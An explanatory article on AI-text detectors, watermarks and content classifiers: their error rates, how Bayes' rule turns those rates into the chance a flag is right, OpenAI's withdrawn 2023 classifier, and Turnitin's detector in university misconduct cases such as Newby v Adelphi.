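# When AI labs should release, label or withdraw safety tools of uncertain accuracy

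## Safety tools and what their error rates mean

A safety tool is software that a company or research group offers to others to reduce a harm linked to AI or to online content. Some tools estimate whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay, and others block a chatbot's harmful answer before the user sees it. These tools make mistakes, but people still act on their output, as when universities open misconduct cases or platforms take down posts. An AI company that has built such a tool must decide whether to release it, what warnings to include, and sometimes whether to withdraw it. Doctors and regulators have long faced the same decisions about diagnostic tests, and much of the vocabulary for a tool's errors comes from medicine.

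### The kinds of tool

The best-known of these tools are classifiers of AI-written text. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Developers collect writing samples from people and from language models, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, describes two versions of this method. In the first, developers choose the features themselves, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a sequence of words. In the second, a pretrained model learns its own features from raw text. The second version tends to do slightly better on familiar material, but its results are hard to explain and its accuracy can fall sharply on new kinds of writing. Hao, who works at the testing organisation ETS, dismissed asking a chatbot whether AI wrote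 a text as highly unreliable. That judgement is already out of date. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the latest general-purpose models match the best purpose-built detectors when given only the text and a plain prompt.

A watermark detector works only if the generator puts a matching watermark, a hidden statistical signal, in its output. In text, a common method nudges the model towards a designated subset of tokens (the word fragments from which it composes sentences), and the detector checks whether those tokens appear more often than expected by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced such a watermark for future Claude models, to determine how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text. Finding a watermark is good evidence that the model was involved, but failing to find one means little,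 since the writer may have used a model without a watermark or paraphrased the watermark away.

Provenance checkers read data, attached to or embedded in content, that records where the content came from and how it changed. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), stores this data in cryptographically signed metadata. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the record since signing; the record may leave events out, and the scene in the picture may still be false. A screenshot can also strip the metadata. The public checker described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore looks for both C2PA metadata and a watermark, and gives an inconclusive result when it finds neither.

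Harmful-content classifiers screen what users type and what models answer, and flag material such as harassment or instructions for violence. OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers can call from their own software, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, together with a yes-or-no flag. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not reveal the threshold that turns a score into a flag. Whether content should be flagged can also depend on where the classifier is used. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a classifier whose rules each operator can write, gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health platform.

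### What a maker can do with an imperfect tool

The maker of such a tool can publish it with or without an accuracy label, which states the tool's error rates, the conditions in which the maker measured them and the uses the tool is unfit for. The maker can also restrict access to chosen users, withhold the tool or withdraw it after release.

OpenAI has tried most of these approaches. Its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) offered a text classifier to anyone, with error rates and a list of limitations. A notice on the same page says that OpenAI removed the tool six months later because of its low accuracy. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) offered an image classifier only to applicants such as research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits. An update to that page disclosed that the company had developed a text watermarking method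 and was still considering it. Restricting or withholding tools also has drawbacks. A 2024 case study from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, acknowledges that if OpenAI controls access to the image classifier, the public can't use it to check directly where an image came from. Teachers who can't get a careful tool from an AI company can also still buy a carelessly made one elsewhere.

### From a score to a flag

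Schnell (2026) observes in *Who Wrote This?* that when a detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated", the number could be the estimated probability that AI wrote the essay, the estimated share of sentences that look machine-made, or a raw model score rescaled to resemble a probability. An instructor who sees the label will naturally assume the first.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item. Two rates describe the tool at that threshold. The detection rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of true cases the tool flags. The false positive rate, which is one minus specificity in medical terms, is the share of innocent cases it flags. Testers measure both rates on items whose origin they already know. The instructor doesn't know a flagged item's origin, and so needs the positive predictive value, the share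 of flagged items that are true cases. That value also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are true cases.

Bayes' rule ties these quantities together. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. An item drawn at random has a probability of *b* × *d* of being a true case that the tool flags, and a probability of (1 − *b*) × *f* of being an innocent one that it flags. So:

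positive predictive value = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate checks 1,000 essays. If AI wrote 100 of them, the detector correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 91% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote only 10, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 human essays, so only 48% of its flags are correct. Jia and colleagues get the same figure when they put these rates into the formula for synthetic images. An accusation based only on a flag from the same detector is therefore fairly safe in the first case, but slightly more likely to be wrong than right in the second.

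The same arithmetic is easier to remember as odds. Dividing *d* by *f* gives 90, so a flag from this detector multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 90: odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 11. The tool with the higher ratio gives more trustworthy flags at any base rate, but they may still not be trustworthy enough. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows this for tools that look for invalid citations in research papers. If 2% of citations had errors, only 4% of the flags from the model GPT-5.1 would be correct, which implies that a flag from it merely doubles the odds that a citation is invalid.

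People are bad at estimating how likely a positive test result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example, a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of women with one positive result have the disease, yet physicians asked for that figure have often given the sensitivity instead. Instructors who use AI-writing detectors also seldom know the base rate, which is the share of essays written by AI. Schnell calculates that if a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, 16% of its flags are correct when AI wrote 1% of the essays and 95% are correct when AI wrote half.

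### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold spares more innocent items and lets more true cases through; lowering it does the reverse. No setting gets rid of both errors as long as some texts could have come from either source. Schnell pictures human and AI writing as two lotteries over all possible essays. Even a detector that knew the odds in both lotteries perfectly would have to guess the likelier source of each essay, and would sometimes be wrong. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

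½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical lotteries to 1 for lotteries with no essay in common. A better model can approach this floor but cannot get under it. What can lower the floor is better evidence, such as a longer text or a watermark.

Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other, so a fair comparison of tools holds one error rate fixed. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes a "policy cap" that the researchers Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas propose. An institution first sets the largest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5% of human writing, and then asks which detector catches the most AI writing within that limit. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) applies the same procedure to harmful-content classifiers with a looser cap of 5%. Its own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the runner-up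 66.1%. Some of the rival models had little room to reduce one error without greatly increasing the other. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to meet the cap excluded many true positives along with the false ones.

Institutions that combine several detectors also trade more false positives for fewer misses, perhaps without noticing, even if they leave each detector's threshold unchanged. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 language models, and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A journal that ran all 23 and acted on any flag would catch 98.6% of abstracts rewritten by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, but would also flag 11.9% of human-written ones. That second figure would have been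 about 21% if the detectors' errors were fully independent, but they tended to flag the same human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on data from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer.

Small choices about what counts as a flag have similar effects. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested commercial detectors on application essays written before ChatGPT existed. For one detector, counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use and lowering the confidence required raised the false positive rate about tenfold. Applicants also submit several essays each. At a 1% false positive rate per essay, someone with four essays has nearly a 4% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

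A single accuracy figure, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show any of these differences. With 10 AI essays in 1,000, the detector in the worked example is 98.9% accurate, slightly less than the 99% for a program that never flags anything. The figure can mislead even on a balanced test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on the same items, half of them harmful. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were both about 86% accurate, but Qwen wrongly flagged 18.6% of the harmless items and missed 8.7% of the harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. On a platform where 50 posts in 1,000 are harmful, those rates would mean roughly 177 wrong flags and 4 misses with Qwen, against 92 and 10 with gpt-5.4-mini. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a miss does, and the operators of a platform for children may well choose differently from those of a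 forum for novelists.

### Why a measured rate may not hold in use

Each rate above depends on the test items used to measure it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark, then ran the detector on web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered within websites, so the detector was probably reacting more to page templates than to prose. It also caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, about half its rate for English.

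New language models can reduce a detector's accuracy more than new texts can. Nakajima and Mizuno tested detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier models, like those a school or journal has on the day a new model appears. Detection stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 new models. It dropped to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, from above 99% for the release just before Muse-Glimmer. These drops occurred where the new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors. Hao found a similar break separating GPT-5 and o4-mini from OpenAI's earlier models. Retraining on the new model alone doesn't solve the problem, because old text stays in circulation and a detector trained only on the latest OpenAI models catches almost nothing that GPT-4 rewrote.

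These shifted rates change how likely a flag is to be correct, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. To illustrate, the table takes the detector from the worked example and changes one rate at a time.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags at a 10% base rate | Correct flags at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% (as in the worked example) | 91% | 48% |
| 90% | 4.5% (English-only web pages) | 69% | 17% |
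| 90% | 28.5% (bilingual web pages) | 26% | 3% |
| 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer) | 1% | 30% | 4% |

The last row shows that when a detector stops catching AI text, most of the writers it flags are honest, even though it flags no more honest writers than before.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the text's length and subject. Chicago Booth reports that three commercial detectors did reasonably well on longer passages but lost accuracy below 50 words. At the extreme, Hao remarks, it is meaningless to ask who wrote a single word. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), detectors can falsely flag technical writing because its narrow vocabulary resembles that of AI-generated text.

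Studies differ on whether AI-text detectors are biased against second-language writers. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them. A year later, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no bias against non-native writers. The two results are compatible, since the makers of the 2023 tools had apparently not planned for such writers, while Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on the population they had built them for. Neither result is strong evidence about a detector on sale today, which would have to be tested on the writers in question.

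Sometimes a test defines AI prose differently from the people who use the detector. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. If a student let a chatbot fix the commas in an essay, flagging it would be correct under the benchmarks' definition but a false positive under Pangram's, so published error rates depend on which definition the test uses.

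### From error to harm

An error rate measures how often a tool is wrong, but the harm depends on how people use its outputs. Visokay and colleagues could use a detector that flagged more than a quarter of innocent bilingual pages because they wanted a total and accused nobody. The simplest correction for estimating a total subtracts the false positive rate from the share of items flagged, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In the worked example with 10 AI essays, the detector flags 1.89% of the essays, and (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives the true share of 1%. About half of the flags on individual students are wrong, but the corrected total for the class is right as long as the error rates still hold.

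Other users act on each flag. Nakajima and Mizuno note that in 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened submissions to its position paper track with a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the track, without review. They add that after a false flag, authors have to contest the verdict and may lose the publication, while after a miss, reviewers and editors spend their time on a text whose origin they misunderstand.

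Moving from a flag to a penalty requires several inferences that the tool cannot make. Schnell lists them in order: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this person used the machine, and doing so broke the rules. A detector can provide evidence for the first and perhaps the second, but the others need evidence from elsewhere. Jia and colleagues conclude that the action should be in proportion to the evidence, so a score that justifies a closer look may be far too weak for a public accusation. For rights disputes over images, they add that stronger sanctions require a way for the other party to respond.

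Human review is the usual safeguard, but it works only to the extent that the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Hu simulated sending a reviewer the half of the items on which each model was least confident. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, it was still 24.7%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes and no reviewer would have seen them. Only the person affected can catch such mistakes, and they need evidence to contest them. Hao recommends keystroke logs or video of the writing session as supplementary evidence. A testing company can collect these routinely, but a student who wrote the essay at home may have nothing except the essay.

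## OpenAI's 2023 text classifier

OpenAI released a text classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later. By the company's own figures, published on the day of release, the classifier caught only about a quarter of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one in eleven human-written texts. OpenAI had released its first text detectors in 2019.

### The GPT-2 detector of 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages between February and November 2019 because it worried that people would use the larger versions for fake news and spam. It published a detector of GPT-2's output with the largest version. OpenAI built the detector by further training RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, to distinguish GPT-2's writing from the kind of web pages GPT-2 had learned from.

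*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the GPT-2 detector was about 95% accurate on 5,000 human and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, each 510 tokens long. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, gives 95% as the detection rate, which is a different quantity, and neither figure determines the false positive rate.

The result also depended on how GPT-2 had produced the text. The model picks each token from a list of candidates, and its user can set how many of the most likely ones it considers. Detectors trained on text from one setting were sometimes only about 50% accurate on text from another, no better than chance. Training on text from a more varied setting removed most of that drop. Accuracy passed 90% only for texts of about 70 words or more, and text from larger models was harder to detect.

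OpenAI judged 95% too low for the detector to be used alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata. Solaiman and colleagues gave the time someone took to write a text as an example of such metadata, and said the field of education might need it. OpenAI released the detector anyway to help researchers, but conceded that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

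### The classifier and its accuracy label

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) reports that New York City, Los Angeles and other large school districts had begun to block it by the new year. Lama Ahmad, who helped create OpenAI's classifier, told CNN in a story carried by ABC 17 News that educators had been asking for such a tool. On 31 January 2023, OpenAI put the classifier on a free web page, open to anyone with an account.

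To train the classifier, which was a fine-tuned language model, OpenAI collected texts that it believed people had written, including answers written to help train an earlier model. It split each text into a prompt and a response, then had a range of language models write their own responses to the same prompts. It used 34 models from five organisations, according to a company statement in Business Standard. Because the human and machine responses to each prompt covered the same topic, the classifier had to learn from differences in the writing rather than in subject.

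The classifier gave each text a score from 0 to 1, which the web page turned into one of five labels. To keep false positives low, OpenAI reserved the top label, "likely AI-generated", for texts that scored above 0.98. On what the company called a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier gave that label to 26% of AI texts, but also to 9% of human texts.

The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* also reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.97 on its validation set but only 0.66 on the challenge set. The 2019 detector scored 0.95 and 0.43, so on the challenge set it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than AI text. OpenAI was right that the new classifier was significantly more reliable on recent models,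 but the older detector it was compared with did worse than guessing on the challenge set.

The announcement listed six limitations:

1. The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and sometimes wrong on longer ones.
2. It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with high confidence.
3. It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code.
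4. It couldn't classify highly predictable text. A list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it.
5. People could edit AI text to evade it, and OpenAI did not know whether detectors or evaders would have the advantage in the long run.
6. It could be extremely confident and wrong about texts unlike those it had learned from.

Student essays could easily fall under the sixth. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had not yet evaluated the classifier on them or on texts people and AI had written together. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Releases Tool To Detect AI-Written Content* quotes an FAQ on the tool's page saying that the classifier was also likely to make mistakes on children's writing.

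OpenAI's accuracy label was unusually frank, but its advice on use was inconsistent. In the announcement, OpenAI told people not to use the classifier as "a primary decision-making tool", but on the tool's page it asked only that the result not be the "sole evidence". A teacher who relied mainly on a flag and added a vague impression of the student would have followed the advice on the tool's page but not the advice in the announcement.

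OpenAI said it was releasing the classifier to get feedback on "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful", and gave teachers, students and parents a form for replies. It also told CNN, in remarks that Entrepreneur repeated, that it hoped to deter people from passing off AI text as their own. The two aims conflict, because a detector deters cheating only if students believe it works.

### What a flag was worth

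Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors* suggested reading the published rates as people had learned to read those of Covid tests. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the essays a teacher checks. The share of "likely" flags that are correct is then

(0.20 × 0.26) / (0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.09) = 0.052 / 0.124 ≈ 42%

If 10% of the texts checked are AI-written, a text labeled "likely AI-generated" has about a 24% chance of being AI-written. The same calculation works for the other four labels, using the shares of human and AI texts that The Decoder reports as receiving each one.

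| Label | Score | Human texts | AI texts | Chance that AI wrote it, 20% base rate | Chance that AI wrote it, 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 9% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 0.1–0.45 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Unclear | 0.45–0.9 | 50% | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| Possibly | 0.9–0.98 | 21% | 28% | 25% | 13% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 42% | 24% |

If AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, the classifier would label about 12 of the 100 "likely AI-generated". Seven of those 12 would be written by humans, and 15 of the AI essays would not get the label. A teacher who also counted "possibly" as a flag would catch about 11 of the 20 AI essays but suspect 24 honest students. The wording of the labels is misleading, because at either base rate an essay labelled "likely AI-generated" was more likely to be written by a human.

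A flag from the classifier multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 26/9, or about 2.9, so a teacher who already thought the chances were even could move to 74%. The flag can't support an accusation, but it can add to other evidence, which is roughly what OpenAI meant by using the classifier as a complement to other methods. This works only if the teacher's earlier suspicion has a separate basis, such as a missing draft or a source that doesn't exist. A teacher who was suspicious because the prose seemed flat and formulaic may be counting the same evidence twice.

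A teacher could also use the flag as a reason to talk to the student. That does little harm if the questions are neutral, but more than half of those conversations would be with students who had done nothing wrong, and the teacher couldn't tell them what had triggered the flag. Jan Leike, another of the classifier's authors, told O'Brien and Gecker that OpenAI didn't know what patterns the classifier relied on. The tool couldn't clear students either, because at the 20% base rate, an essay without the "likely" label still had a 17% chance of being AI-written.

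These figures hold only if classroom essays resemble the challenge set, which OpenAI described only as English texts. Journalists' small tests at launch suggest that some human writing was easier to classify. Tangermann found in *We Tested OpenAI's New AI-Detector and Uhhhhh* that the classifier cleared all ten human-written blog samples and labelled four of ten ChatGPT samples "likely". Even with a false positive rate of 9%, a test of ten human-written samples would produce no false flags about four times in ten. When Search Engine Journal tested an unedited ChatGPT essay, the classifier rated it "possibly", then "unclear" after the tester accepted a few corrections from the writing assistant Grammarly.

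### Teachers' use of the tool

There is little documentation of how teachers used the classifier in the six months it was available. The clearest sign of its influence on schools comes from launch day, when Devin Page, a technology specialist for a public school district in Maryland, told O'Brien and Gecker that he expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. If any district reasoned that way, it relaxed a ban partly because of a tool that missed three-quarters of AI text. Outside schools, someone built *OpenAI text classifier*, a plug-in that let website editors run the classifier from a toolbar.

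The large numbers in press reports from that year are for other products, so they aren't evidence that schools adopted OpenAI's classifier. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) cites an announcement by the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin that its detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. The waiting list of 23,000 teachers that Tangermann mentions was for GPTZero, a detector by a Princeton student. Still, the lack of documented cases isn't good evidence that teachers ignored OpenAI's classifier, since any teacher with an account could paste in an essay and act on the answer without leaving a public record.

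### The withdrawal

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a note at the top of the January post, writing that the classifier was no longer available as of 20 July 2023 "due to its low rate of accuracy". The company said it was working to incorporate feedback, was researching better ways to establish the provenance of text, and had committed to helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The tool's own address showed a "Page Not Found" message, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available*. Press reports followed within days, and several described the removal as quiet.

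The note included no new error rate, so readers couldn't tell whether the classifier had got worse since January or was just as inaccurate as before. OpenAI also didn't describe the feedback it had received, although it had said it released the classifier to get feedback. The note had no advice for teachers who had already acted on a flag or students who had been punished because of one, and it didn't mention contacting users. The classifier required an account, so OpenAI could have reached its users more easily than if they had been anonymous.

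The note left gaps that people filled with their own conclusions. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) quotes an Australian professor who reasoned that if OpenAI couldn't detect AI text, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". Nothing in the note discouraged this inference, but it doesn't follow. One classifier's failure is weak evidence that another trained on different data would fail, and OpenAI had no special access to the many other companies' models.

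OpenAI withdrew the better of its two detectors. The 2019 detector, which had an AUC of 0.43 on the challenge set, remains in use, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. In the accompanying description, *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, Hugging Face's staff, not OpenAI's, strongly advise against using it to accuse undergraduates of cheating with ChatGPT. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, chose this detector because free access might make it more widely used. They ran it on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of those from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. The difference is small, and the researchers couldn't rule out that AI had written some of the posts.

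### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Low accuracy alone can't explain why OpenAI withdrew the classifier when it did. At launch, Leike and Ahmad told reporters that it would sometimes be wrong, and the announcement included its 26% detection rate and 9% false positive rate.

The classifier may have become less accurate as newer models appeared. OpenAI had reported at launch that it performed worse on text from larger models, and the company released GPT-4 in March. A decline is plausible, but OpenAI has published no measurement that would confirm it, and it described the accuracy rate as "low", which does not suggest that the rate had fallen.

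Evidence of unfairness had also grown. In April, Liang and colleagues published the experiment on non-native writers, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). At least one of the seven detectors wrongly flagged 89 of the 91 essays by these writers, and all seven flagged 18 of them. The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. OpenAI's list of six limitations had not included this problem. However, the OpenAI detector that Chambers and Kelley identify among the seven dates from 2019, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the tool OpenAI withdrew.

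The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* speculates that the release was "anti-marketing", meant to show that detectors in general don't work. OpenAI did have an interest in schools accepting ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already questioned how long detectors would remain useful. But the theory has no support beyond a motive. The same article links the note's promise about audio and images to voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. Those commitments might explain the note's wording, but not why OpenAI withdrew a text classifier.

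OpenAI gave its fullest account a month after the withdrawal, in an FAQ for educators. VentureBeat's *OpenAI wants teachers to use ChatGPT for education* quotes the FAQ as saying that no released detector, including OpenAI's, had "proven to reliably distinguish" AI text from human text. A detector OpenAI trained had mistaken Shakespeare and the US Declaration of Independence for machine writing. OpenAI had also seen signs that the detector might do more harm to students with English as a second language and students who wrote in a terse or formulaic style. The current version, OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, says detectors were not reliable enough given that educators might make judgements with "potentially lasting consequences" for students, a consideration missing from the July note.

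This points to a change of standard, which fits the record better than the other explanations. In January OpenAI asked whether an imperfect tool could be useful to people who followed its warnings. In the FAQ it asked whether the tool was safe to give to people who might use it to judge students. A tool can meet the first standard and fail the second with the same error rates. It is still unclear what the company learned in between, because neither the note nor the FAQ includes what teachers wrote on the feedback form. Teachers may have ignored the warnings, or they may have followed them and found that such weak evidence didn't help.

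## AI-writing detectors in universities

Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, launched an AI-writing detector on 4 April 2023, while OpenAI's classifier was still online. Teachers had to seek out OpenAI's tool and paste an essay into it, but Turnitin's detector ran on the essays students were already submitting through their university's software. Even an instructor who had never thought of checking for AI would see a score.

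### A detector that arrived switched on

Universities had little time to decide whether they wanted Turnitin's AI-writing detector. Vanderbilt University's *Turnitin’s New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)* (2023) introduced it to faculty as it went live. The university disabled it that August, objecting in *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) that Turnitin had switched it on with less than 24 hours' notice, offered no way to turn it off at the time and never explained how it worked.

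Colorado State University opted out of the launch of Turnitin's AI-writing detector by asking, with other members of a university consortium, to join the company's "suppression list". The university's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* objects that every essay would otherwise get a score, whether or not the instructor wanted one. It also points out that nobody can verify the score. A plagiarism report shows the copied passage beside its source, but AI-written text has no source to show.

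Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said in Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) that almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had the detector enabled by July 2023. The detector was on by default, so the figure probably shows how few universities opted out more than how many weighed the evidence and chose it. The default was important because Turnitin is so widely used. More than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students license the company's software, according to Undark (2025).

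### What the percentage means

Turnitin reports the percentage of an essay's text that its model attributes to AI, which is not the probability that AI wrote the essay. Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) explains that the software cuts the essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, and that the model scores each sentence from 0 to 1.

At launch, Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Seven weeks later, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory tests. It had run 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT through the detector and found that scores under 20% were wrong more often than higher ones. The detector flagged less than 1% of human-written documents if only scores above 20% counted as flags. People who quote the 1% figure often leave out this condition.

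Turnitin responded by putting an asterisk beside scores under 20%, raising the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changing how it treated a document's opening and closing sentences, which had produced many false positives. It considered hiding the low scores, but teachers said they wanted the information. It hid them in July 2024, after instructors had spent nearly fourteen months seeing numbers the company knew were less reliable. *AI writing detection model*, Turnitin's list of updates, records that scores from 1% to 19% now appear as an asterisk with no number and no highlighted text.

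Turnitin also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, but this figure is one minus the positive predictive value. Customers had asked how often the detector highlights a sentence that a person wrote. Turnitin answered that about 4 of every 100 highlighted sentences may be human-written, which depends on how much AI text the sample contained. In an essay written entirely by a student, for example, every highlighted sentence is a mistake. More than half of the wrongly highlighted sentences in the sample were right next to AI writing.

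Turnitin has updated the detector several times since. In its notes for October 2025 and February 2026, the company promises better detection and a low false positive rate but gives no new figures. Old reports keep their original scores. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft and a final version could score differently because the model had changed between them. This matters if an investigator treats a jump in the score as evidence.

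Before launching its detector, Turnitin said in a March 2023 FAQ that the detector's percentage score should not be the sole basis for action. Its product guide, *AI Writing Detection*, still warns against using the score as the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* credits the company with detailed launch guidance, including advice to take its predictions with "a big grain" of salt. Like OpenAI's advice about "sole evidence", Turnitin's warning doesn't specify how much other evidence is enough.

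### From a score to a penalty

An instructor reads a detector's score, suspects the student and refers the case to an integrity office. An officer or panel decides whether the student broke the rules and, if so, chooses a penalty. The student may then appeal. A lawsuit against Adelphi University, in New York State, made an unusually complete example of this process public.

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay on 7 November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it a zero. Newby denied using AI when they met on 20 November, and the professor filed a violation report that day, citing Turnitin's score of 100% and concluding that AI had produced the essay. Newby sent the integrity officer a written denial, with results from two other detectors that his parents had tried, both showing a 0% chance of AI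 writing. On 3 December the officer notified him that he was responsible for the violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The next day the professor wrote to Newby, somewhat surprised. He had expected the integrity office to examine the file and make its own decision, but its system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default. The officer's notice, however, had said that the professor had found Newby responsible. Turnitin warns users to apply human judgement in addition to its score, but the professor and the officer each appear to have left that judgement to the other. Newby appealed to the same officer, who replied that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

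In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding on 28 January and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had denied Newby the adviser its own rules promised, that the officer had ignored the results from the other detectors, and that Newby had no real appeal because it went to the person who had made the decision. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI. The opinion doesn't contain that finding or assess Turnitin's accuracy. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline decides only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules.

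The ruling is therefore a precedent about procedure, and it carries limited weight because it came from a trial court. Its point about the ignored evidence could also lend weight to detector results of unknown accuracy. Students are entitled to have their evidence considered, but a free detector that returns 0% needs an accuracy label as much as one that returns 100%, and the court did not discuss error rates for either.

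Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* barred staff from forwarding an allegation based only on Turnitin's score. But *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, found emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. A paramedic student whose essay had scored 84% asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

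Some of the harm came before universities reached any finding. Australian Catholic University took six months to clear a nursing student named Madeleine, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate position. Even if a university tells staff that a flag is only a reason to investigate, the investigation may itself penalise a student if it delays her results while she is applying for jobs.

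According to internal documents seen by the ABC, ACU recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called those figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Nobody has published the number of students wrongly accused, and it can't be calculated from these figures, because the university disputes the total, the quarter includes other kinds of misconduct, and a panel may dismiss a case for lack of proof whether or not the student cheated. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

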